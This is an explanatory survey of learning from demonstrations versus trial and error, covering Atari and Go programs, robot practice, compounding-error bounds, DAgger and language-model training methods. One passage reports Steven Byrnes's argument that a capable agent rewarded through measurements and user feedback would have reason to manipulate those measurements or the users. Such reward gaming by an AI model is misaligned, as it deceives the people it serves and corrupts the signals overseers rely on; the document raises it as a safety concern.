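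Demonstrations can save a machine many attempts even when it has a good description of each situation. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) considers learners whose description can express the best policy perfectly. On some problems, such a learner still needs exponentially many attempts to find that policy by trial and error, but not if it can watch an expert follow it.

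### Starting with demonstrations and continuing with practice

The most common remedy for the limits of pure imitation is to train a program on demonstrations and then let it practise for reward.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, tested this on 42 Atari video games. Their program learned to estimate the total future reward it could expect after each action. It trained on recordings of human play before playing any games itself, then continued to learn from those recordings alongside its own games.

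To stop the program from overestimating actions that the demonstrator never took, Hester and colleagues added a penalty to the training:

penalty = (highest value of Q(a) + m(a) over all actions a) − Q(demonstrated action),

where Q is the estimated value and the margin m is zero for the demonstrated action and positive for every other. Suppose that the margin is 0.8, the demonstrated action has a value of 2.0, and an untried action has a value of 1.5. The untried action then counts as 2.3, and the penalty is 0.3. Training reduces the penalty until every other action's value is at least 0.8 below that of the demonstrated one. Hester and colleagues do not apply the penalty to the program's own games, so rewards earned in practice can later correct these values.

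In the first million steps, the program with demonstrations scored higher than a similar program without them on 41 of the 42 games. The program without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up, or about two months of continuous play at four frames per step and 60 frames a second. Practice also mattered, because the program with demonstrations beat pure imitation on 39 games, though it beat the best human demonstration on only 14.

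### Restarting from the demonstrator's path

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was a well-known test of exploration because the player has to climb ladders, swing on a rope and jump over a skull before earning any reward. A program playing at random finds the first reward about once in half a million steps. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) used a recording of one game but did not train the program to imitate it.

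The program started near the end of the recorded game and learned by trial and error from there. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, it started a little earlier, and so on until it could play the whole game from the beginning. At every stage it had to learn only a short stretch, because it could already play most of what followed.

By Salimans and Chen's reasoning, a 20-step task like the lock takes about 20 × 20 = 400 steps to learn instead of a million. The method requires restoring the game to any point in the recording, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible in the physical world.

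The program scored 74,500, against 71,500 in the demonstration. It collected more diamonds and used a key that reappeared after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. The demonstration saved the program from an almost hopeless search, but training still took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames, which is at least 26 years of play at normal speed.

When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much worse on some other games, such as Pitfall.

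*Go-Explore* (2019), by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, describes a program that recorded the places it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there. It averaged over 43,000 points on the game without any demonstration or game-specific knowledge. Like Salimans and Chen's program, it relied on restoring earlier states, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The result suggests that much of a demonstration's benefit in this game came from showing which places were worth returning to.

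### When human examples were unnecessary

Google DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known case of machines that came to no longer need demonstrations. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), early versions of AlphaGo learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started from random moves.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games against itself, then won all 100 games against the AlphaGo version that had defeated a human champion. The new program also had a different design, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of human examples. In a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained the new type of network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught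 network overtook it in playing strength within a day.

Go has far more possible sequences than the combination lock, but a program gets useful feedback from its first game, because when two copies of it play each other, one wins however badly they both play. Its opponent also improves at the same rate as it does. The rules are known exactly, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and losing harms nobody. Human examples were unnecessary because trial and error was informative, fast and harmless, and few tasks outside games meet all three conditions.

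### Learning the aim, or exploring around the example

A program can also outperform its demonstrators by inferring their goal. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues gave a program several mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The program learned a reward function that gave higher totals to better demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to maximize this reward. On Atari games and simulated robots, it often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The method assumes that the qualities that made some demonstrations better than others can also make a performance better than all of them.

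Advice can have a similar effect. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues tested programs that had access to an adviser's estimate of each action's expected cost. The programs outperformed the adviser by 25% at balancing a simulated pole and by 5.4% at making a simulated figure walk, but reached only 97% of its score on a hopping task. A learner can improve on an imperfect adviser because it can choose an action with a lower estimated cost than the one the adviser would take.

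Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combined imitation with deliberate exploration. Their program sees no true reward. It tries to minimise

(expert's score − program's score) − λ × novelty,

where a second program, trained to tell the two apart, supplies the scores. Novelty measures how badly a model trained on the demonstrations predicts what happens next, and λ determines how much novelty counts. The method also gives a bonus for situations the program has rarely visited. Zhao and colleagues report scores above the expert's on Atari games and simulated robots, with fewer demonstrations than earlier methods had used.

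Rewarding novelty may lead a program to pursue something that the demonstrations did not imply. In many video games, a new screen is a sign of progress, so novelty and success go together. But a kitchen robot could earn a reward for novelty by dropping plates, without making progress on its task.

### Robots that practise

Trial and error is harder for a robot than in a video game, because each attempt takes real time and someone may have to tidy up afterwards. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a robot-control model, π∗0.6, on demonstrations, corrections and practice. According to the company's paper, *π∗0.6* (2025), demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely make it reliable or as fast as a person.

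In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot then attempted the task by itself, and a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert took over by remote control when the robot made a mistake.

To find out which actions had helped, Amin and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much time remained until the task was finished. They labelled an action "good" if it brought success closer than predicted and "bad" if it delayed success. Human corrections were always labelled "good". They trained the robot on all the actions, so it also learned from its failures. After training, the robot's instructions included the "good" label.

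Practice more than doubled robots' successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. They succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. Robots that learned only from demonstrations and corrections were worse at folding T-shirts and shorts than those that also learned from their own attempts.

The robots needed far fewer attempts than the Atari programs. For T-shirts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Attempts were limited to ten minutes, so each of these rounds took at most 160 hours of robot time. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

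Demonstrations made this possible by producing a robot that already succeeded fairly often. If a robot succeeds in half its attempts, almost any batch of trials contains both successes and failures to compare. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the same 960 trials would almost certainly contain only failures. Demonstrations save more than the robot's own time, but the saving also depends on human labour. Amin and colleagues note that people still have to judge results, make corrections and reset the scene, and that the method explores only through random variation and human help.

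Programs that use websites and other software face a related difficulty, because many websites give no clear signal that a task has succeeded. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), Zhang and colleagues had language-model agents try alternatives to an expert's actions and learn from what happened next, without any reward. In one version, the agents learned to predict the results of their actions. In the other, they compared those results with the result of the expert's action and explained in writing why the expert's choice was better. Both versions improved on imitation alone across eight environments. Where rewards were available, reinforcement learning also worked better when it started from these agents.

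### Agents that learn to use others

In all of these methods, a designer decides what the program copies and when. A more flexible agent would discover for itself that others are worth watching, which the snerdwumps and tournament agents could not do. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces this ability.

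Their agents moved around a grid and earned rewards for visiting several goals in a particular order that they did not know in advance. An expert that knew the order moved around the same grid. The agents got no reward for copying the expert, and they usually did not learn to use it.

Agents learned to copy experts only when they were penalised for visiting goals in the wrong order, which made trial and error a worse way to find the order. They were also trained to predict what they would see next, which required them to keep track of what the expert was doing. They could then use this information to choose their own actions. Agents trained this way could follow new experts in unfamiliar environments, while agents trained by standard imitation learning generalised poorly.

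Following an expert is of limited use if the agent performs poorly without one. Ndousse and colleagues therefore alternated between training agents with experts and training them alone. These agents kept what they had learned from the experts and performed better by themselves than agents that had always trained alone.

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in a three-dimensional world where agents also had to visit goals in an unknown order. They gave the agents a memory and an extra task that directed their attention to the expert's position. The expert sometimes disappeared during training, so the agents had to remember the route. They also varied the worlds and adjusted their difficulty as the agents improved.

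The trained agents could watch a person complete a new route and then repeat it after the person had left, although their training had included no recordings of people. They learned to copy through a very long period of trial and error, and could then learn each new route almost immediately by copying. However, the tasks were narrow, and because the demonstrators were reliable, the agents had little need to judge whom to copy, which is a large part of the problem for people and animals.

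Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* whether such agents could build on one another's knowledge. Each new generation learned alongside the previous one but also had to explore on its own. When training balanced social learning with independent exploration, later generations outperformed agents that had gained the same total experience in a single lifetime. This fits the population models, in which copying raises a group's performance when someone also adds new information.

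### The case for an "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalised from such results in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They proposed that systems move from learning only from human data to learning through their own interactions, according to the summary in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a recorded talk by Sutton.

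Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can make a machine competent at many things but is unlikely to take it far beyond human ability. Developers have already used much of the best human data, and it cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. A machine that learns from its own experience keeps producing new data, which becomes more useful as the machine improves. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

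Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the results of actions. If a person rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the machine can learn only what that person already recognises as good. The reward for a cake recipe could instead come from people who have eaten the cake. They imagine agents that pursue goals over months or years and learn continuously from what happens.

Neither AlphaProof nor π∗0.6 began from nothing, which counts against treating AlphaGo Zero as the model for every task. Physical Intelligence also expects demonstrations to remain the way to define new behaviours, with practice used to perfect them. These points are compatible with Silver and Sutton's main point, because they don't deny that human data is useful at the start.

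Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more serious problem in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Silver and Sutton suggest combining measurements such as heart rate or exam results into a reward and adjusting it based on user feedback. Byrnes argues that an agent capable enough to pursue such a reward effectively would also have reason to manipulate the measurements or the users. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the rules determine who has won and the player cannot change them.

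Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that act independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that reason less like people may be harder to understand. They also see advantages for safety. An agent that learns continuously could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it, and the time needed for experiments in the physical world may slow how quickly such agents improve. But an agent that learns from a bad result learns too late if the result can't be undone.

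## How do an imitator's errors grow, and when does asking the demonstrator help?

A program that learns by imitation avoids much of the trial and error of learning alone, but it can drift into situations that its demonstrations never covered. Behaviour cloning trains a program to predict the demonstrator's actions. In most prediction problems, such as labelling photographs, a wrong answer doesn't affect the next input. But when a program steers a car slightly wrong, it changes what its camera records next. If the demonstrator always kept to the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of returning from the edge, so a program that has drifted there is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

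### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task takes H steps, each worth at most 1 unit of reward, and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Let ε be the program's error rate, the average chance per step that it would choose a different action from the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator reaches.

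Over H steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most H × ε. Until its first mistake, the program does exactly what the demonstrator would have done. After that, it can lose at most H units of reward. Therefore

demonstrator's value − program's value ≤ H × (H × ε) = H²ε.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound on lost reward is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the total reward available. A program that is right 99% of the time may therefore have no guarantee of getting any reward.

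The bound is somewhat pessimistic. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the program then fails on the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up these losses, weighted by their chances, for an error rate of 1% gives the third column below.

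| Steps in the task | Loss if each mistake costs one step | Loss if the program never recovers | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 |

Lengthening a task from 10 steps to 20 almost quadruples the loss of a program that never recovers from a mistake. At 100 steps, the program loses more than a third of the reward, although it makes only one mistake per hundred decisions while on the demonstrator's path.

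A program can also make many errors without going permanently off course. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 1% in training can lead to about 29 wrong items out of 100.

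These calculations take the error rate as given and don't show how large it will be after a certain number of demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell used an example to show that the bound can be reached, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would copy the demonstrator in that example perfectly after a single demonstration.

### Asking the demonstrator

A natural remedy is to collect the demonstrator's advice in the situations where the program actually ends up. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

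1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the program trains on the recording.
2. The program performs the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken there.
3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains again on the whole set.
4. The program and the demonstrator repeat steps 2 and 3, and the designer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

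The demonstrator can also share control during the early rounds, when the program makes many mistakes and would otherwise visit situations that a better policy never reaches. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger often worked best when the program had sole control after the first round. In their tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game, with a human demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program supplied the labels. In on-policy distillation, a closely related method, a teacher model grades a language model's own answers.

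DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a single mistake can cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the program acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the program chooses a different action at that step, and then it costs at most u. If the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself is ε, moving the handover from the first step to the last costs at most u × ε for each of H steps. After enough rounds, DAgger therefore produces a policy for which

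demonstrator's value − program's value ≤ u × H × ε + a constant.

With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and u = 1, the first term is 1 instead of 100. The number of rounds this requires grows roughly in proportion to u × H.

A task is recoverable if u stays small however long the task is. Later papers write the same quantity as μ and define it as the largest value of

Q(demonstrator's action) − Q(other action)

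over all situations and actions, where Q is the total future reward if the demonstrator acts from then on. A car that has drifted towards the edge of a wide road is easy to bring back, so the mistake costs little. On a cliff road, the same mistake may cost everything that remains of the journey. Then u is close to H, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger also collects its labels after the program has acted, whereas an agent that must avoid fatal mistakes has to ask beforehand.

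The two bounds also define ε differently. For cloning, ε is the error rate on the demonstrator's own path. For DAgger, it is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve across all the situations the program reached during training, including those off the demonstrator's path. If those situations are harder to learn, some of DAgger's apparent advantage disappears.

### Why queries may not help

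Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the quadratic growth without assuming that the imitator can recover from mistakes. They compared a program that receives N recorded demonstrations with one that makes N attempts and can ask the demonstrator what to do in every situation it reaches. The task has S possible situations, and the right action in each may change from step to step.

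In the worst case, both programs lose an amount of the order of

S × H² / N.

Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, so no method of asking questions can improve on it by more than a constant factor. This is because some situations never come up during training, and if one comes up later, the program has no information about what the demonstrator would do there or where each action would lead. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a task in which this lack of information reduces the reward as much as possible. Their result is compatible with DAgger's guarantee, because a mistake in that task can lose a large part of the remaining reward.

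An exact model of the task, such as a perfect simulator, can reduce the program's loss even where asking the demonstrator questions does not. The loss can fall to the order of S × H^1.5 / N, which at 100 steps is ten times smaller than without the model, ignoring constants. The method copies the demonstrator in situations the recordings cover. Elsewhere, it uses the model to choose actions that lead to the same mix of situations as the demonstrator's actions.

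### When cloning is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can do as well as interactive methods such as DAgger on long tasks if the program can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. For more than a decade before that, researchers had usually taken the earlier theory to mean that long tasks call for interactive methods.

Suppose, for example, that a program has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. Each demonstration rules out every candidate that would have acted differently at any point. A candidate that disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in 10% of attempts has a 90% chance of surviving one demonstration, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving 100. The chance that any such candidate is left after 100 demonstrations is below 3%. The program can therefore be fairly sure that each remaining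 candidate matches the demonstrator from start to finish in more than 90% of attempts, and so loses less than 10% of the total reward. This holds whether an attempt takes 20 steps or 2,000.

The derivation of H²ε multiplies by H twice, once to turn mistakes per step into mistakes per attempt and once to account for the reward a failed attempt can lose. In the example, the demonstrations test whole attempts directly, so only the second multiplication applies.

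Foster and colleagues extended this reasoning to cloning with logarithmic loss, the standard way to train language models. The program assigns a probability to each possible action, and its penalty is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. The penalty is 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%. After n demonstrations by someone who always acts the same way in the same situation, with M candidate policies,

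demonstrator's value − program's value ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The best general guarantee they know of for DAgger is of the order of

μ × H × ln(M) / n.

If every step is worth up to 1 unit, R equals H and both bounds grow in proportion to H. DAgger's bound is better only if μ is much smaller than 1. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of H/n for every set of candidate policies, even if it can query the demonstrator and every mistake is easy to recover from.

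Counting mistakes would give a similar guarantee for cloning if training found a policy that matched every recorded action. In practice, training usually leaves some error, and the effect of that error can grow with H when the program counts mistakes, but not when it uses logarithmic loss.

The result also depends on the program using one rule, or closely related rules, throughout the task. Most practical systems, including language models, use the same network at every step. If a program instead has ten candidate rules for each step and can combine them freely, it has 10^H candidate policies. ln(M) then grows in proportion to H, and the quadratic growth returns. Rajaraman and colleagues studied this kind of problem. Here queries do help if mistakes are recoverable, because DAgger's bound then falls to about μ × ln(M) / n.

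Demonstrators who sometimes act differently in the same situation are harder to copy. In the worst case, a program needs a number of demonstrations proportional to H² to copy them, whether or not it can query them. The number grows only in proportion to H if no single action raises or lowers the future reward by much.

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained programs to make a simulated figure walk and to play the Atari game BeamRider, varying the length of an attempt from 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's total stayed the same at every length. As attempts got longer, the loss hardly changed in the walking task and fell somewhat in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

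In two other tasks, losses did grow with the length of the attempt. The increase was slight when a simulated car had to avoid obstacles, but clear when a language model had to close nested brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues think this happened because longer tasks require a more complicated policy. Consistent with this, a rough measure of the demonstrator network's complexity rose with length, especially for the brackets.

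In all four tasks, the demonstrator was a neural network and the imitator had the same design, so the imitator could represent the demonstrator's policy. That makes these experiments a fair test of the theory, but a robot that learns from a person may be unable to represent that person's policy.

Foster and colleagues describe other cases where queries help for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In one, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can correct any first action. A cloning program has to learn the whole pattern, whereas DAgger can learn just the correction. In another, a certain situation would reveal which policy the demonstrator is following, but the demonstrator never visits it. Cloning and DAgger don't use that situation, but a program that deliberately goes there and asks the demonstrator what to do can identify the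 policy almost immediately.

### Errors that grow exponentially

An imitator can match a demonstrator from start to finish when it has only a few actions to choose from. But a robot's motor commands can take any value within a range, so its actions will nearly always differ slightly from the demonstrator's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

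A simplified version of their argument uses a single number x, the robot's deviation from the demonstrator's path. Left alone, the deviation grows by 5% per step. It may also switch sides at every step, and the robot doesn't know whether it does. If the robot applies a correction of k × x, the next deviation is either

(1.05 + k) × x or (−1.05 + k) × x.

With k = −1.05, the deviation disappears at once in the first case but more than doubles at every step in the second. No value of k makes the deviation shrink in both cases. Demonstrations don't show which correction is needed, because a demonstrator who never leaves the path never makes one.

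Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a similar problem can arise even in systems where disturbances die out if the program does nothing. For some of these systems, the program's error in use over H steps is at least on the order of 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's path, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. If disturbances can grow by themselves, the factor can reach 2^H, or about a million over 20 steps.

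The 2^H result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, whatever kind of policy it produces. The 1.05^H result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random variation. In a simulation of one such system, ordinary cloning performed worse when run as its predictions on held-out demonstrations improved, and random actions did better than any of the trained policies.

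These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' simulated walking figure also had continuous actions, but its losses did not grow noticeably over 500 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Demonstrations that include small deviations and corrections can therefore be more useful than perfect ones.

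### Why robots commit to several actions at once

Many robots that learn by imitation predict a sequence of actions and carry out several before looking again. This practice, called action chunking, helped in the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. A common explanation is that it limits compounding error, because a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. However, chunking also makes the robot slower to react to anything unexpected.

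*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested another explanation. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, but most of these robots see only the last one or two camera images. A person may pause briefly before picking up a table leg. A robot that sees two images can't tell how long it has paused, so it may never move on. Carrying out a longer sequence of actions gets it past the pause.

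The researchers trained programs on four simulated tasks, including furniture assembly, and varied how many actions the programs carried out before looking again, from 1 to 15. Programs that learned from people did best with an intermediate number. Other programs learned from automated demonstrators that had no memory beyond what the program could see, and these did best when they looked again after every action or nearly every action. In the furniture task, adding pauses and hidden plans to the automated demonstrator's behaviour made longer sequences useful again.

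Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly in the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless demonstrator, the best sequence length was four actions, which suggests that compounding error mattered when data were scarce. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best length changed little as data were added.

They also ran three rounds of a form of DAgger in which the demonstrator takes over shortly before a failure, adding 40 corrections per round. This fixed missed insertions and other basic errors, but programs that had learned from the demonstrator with hidden plans still got stuck repeating the same alignment movements. The demonstrator who made the corrections was still using information that these programs lacked.

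Giving the program a longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations, programs that used 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts. The best program with two images carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. The difference is small, but two tasks with real robots, dispensing a single pill and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, showed a similar pattern. Increasing the memory from two images to eight in those tasks lowered the best number of actions to carry out at a time from eight to two and improved the success rate.

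The direct tests of compounding error covered only one task, and Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which long sequences helped even when the demonstrator used no memory. Still, their results show that a robot's failure to follow a demonstration is not in itself evidence of compounding error.

### When the learner cannot copy the demonstrator

A robot with a short memory is an example of misspecification, in which none of the policies available to the learner matches the demonstrator's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to at a junction, and a humanoid robot has different joints from a person. More demonstrations can't remove these differences.

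Such a learner cannot avoid some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it must interact with its environment to find out which ones hurt its performance. In inverse reinforcement learning, the method they study, the learner can save time by starting its practice from situations in the demonstrations, much as Salimans and Chen's program did in Montezuma's Revenge.

But a robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. Or it may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch a person uses to insert it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend also starting from situations the robot can reach and deal with, such as those in recordings of less skilled attempts. They proved that this helps if the added situations cover those that the best policy available to the robot would visit, and it also helped in their experiments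 with simulated movement tasks.

This kind of interaction takes practice time but none of the demonstrator's time. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows when a limited learner benefits from asking the demonstrator. It starts from the idea that predicting how good each action is can be much easier than predicting which one the demonstrator will take. Suppose there are 20 situations, each with two equally good actions. A demonstrator who picks one action for each situation could be following any of about a million policies. All of them earn the same reward, so a learner that knows the actions are equally good doesn't need to know which one the demonstrator prefers.

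Their algorithm, OVI, learns the policy for one step of the task at a time:

1. The program acts according to the policy it has learned for the earlier steps and asks the demonstrator what to do in the situations it reaches.
2. It looks for an estimate of the actions' values under which the demonstrator's choices are better than its own by the widest margin.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η × Q), where Q is the action's estimated value and η sets the size of the change, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
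4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, averages the resulting policies and moves on to the next step of the task.

OVI learns without observing rewards. It assumes only that the correct values, meaning the future rewards if the demonstrator continues the task, are among the value estimates the program can represent. The number of queries its guarantee requires depends on the logarithm of the number of these estimates, not on how complicated the demonstrator's policy is. The number of queries also grows with the fifth power of H, and halving the permitted loss multiplies it by 16 in the general case. Viano and colleagues don't know whether the heavier dependence on H is unavoidable.

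They also proved that recordings alone are not enough under the same assumption. In a family of two-step tasks, any method without queries needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of situations, even though the learner only has to choose between two possible sets of values. OVI solves these tasks with one query in a situation the demonstrator never visits. A learner that aims for the demonstrator's reward without copying every action will reach such situations, which recordings don't cover.

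Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four simulated control tasks, running each test 50 times. The demonstrator was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners were networks with two layers of 2 to 64 units each. Cloning learned from ten demonstrations, while the interactive methods had ten rounds of queries.

Cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks with full-size learners, but both got worse as the learners got smaller. OVI had the best average results across the range of sizes and still did well with two units per layer. A method that estimated values without queries generally deteriorated faster than OVI, so the gain seems to come from combining queries with value estimates. However, the experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, and the guarantee does not cover that version.

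In a separate artificial task, OVI matched the demonstrator's reward much sooner than DAgger did, but only DAgger's behaviour became more similar to the demonstrator's. OVI learns from the demonstrator's actions but aims for the same result, so it is closer to emulation than to imitation.

### What a demonstrator's time buys

Whether it is worth asking the demonstrator depends mainly on what the learner can represent and whether its mistakes are recoverable.

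| Conditions | Learning from recordings | What queries add |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, with one rule for all steps and a limited set of actions | Loss grows in proportion to H at most, if the demonstrator is consistent | No general improvement |
| Each step needs its own rule, and mistakes are recoverable | Loss can grow with H² | Growth in proportion to H |
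| Each step needs its own rule, and mistakes may be irreversible | Loss can grow with H² | Nothing in the worst case |
| Actions are continuous, and demonstrations stay close to one path | Errors can grow exponentially | Examples of how to correct deviations |
| The learner can represent the values of actions but not the demonstrator's policy | May need demonstrations in proportion to the number of situations | Efficient learning with OVI |
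| The demonstrator relies on memory that the learner lacks | The learner may stall or repeat itself | Little, unless the learner gets a longer memory |

In the first case, another ordinary demonstration may be as useful as a round of questions, and the demonstrator doesn't have to watch the learner fail. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound on the loss. When queries help, the demonstrator spends time giving the learner information about situations that the learner reaches but the demonstrator would normally avoid.

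That information can take a lot of work to collect. In the furniture experiment, a person had to review the failed attempts and mark when the demonstrator should have stepped in. Because the corrections depended on how each program failed, Zeng and colleagues needed a new set for every sequence length. They tested only five of the 15 lengths this way, which still took about 1,200 corrections across the two kinds of demonstrator.

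## Should a language model learn from examples or from its own attempts?

Language models, like robots, can learn from examples or from their own attempts. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems or use tools. The main methods for this later training differ in who writes the answers the model learns from and how much feedback comes with each answer.

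### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers written by people or by a stronger model. It is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues studied. If x is a question and y* is an example answer made up of the tokens y*(1), y*(2) and so on, training minimises

SFT loss = −Σ ln π(y*(t) | x, y*(1) … y*(t−1)),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token, and the sum runs over all tokens in the answer. The preceding tokens always come from the example, so the model gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

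In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a result with the known solution or by running tests on code. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the scoring rule in GRPO, a widely used version. Each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and its "advantage" is

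A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

In on-policy distillation, the model (the "student") also writes its own answers, but a teacher model grades every token. Training minimises

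distillation loss = average over the student's answers of Σ KL(student ‖ teacher),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token are:

KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)).

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.31. It is zero when the models assign identical probabilities. Many developers save computation by looking only at the token the student generated. If the student gave that token a probability of 60% and the teacher gave it 5%, the penalty is ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. As in DAgger, the teacher provides feedback on situations that the student's own behaviour produces.

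### How much one answer teaches

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. SFT on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

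A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, whereas feedback on every token carries more information as the answer gets longer. On a hard problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts, a pass or fail carries only about 0.08 bits on average. If the model is trained on a group of eight answers to that problem, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail. Every reward then equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training. Cai and colleagues point out that this happens most often with the problems a model most needs to learn from.

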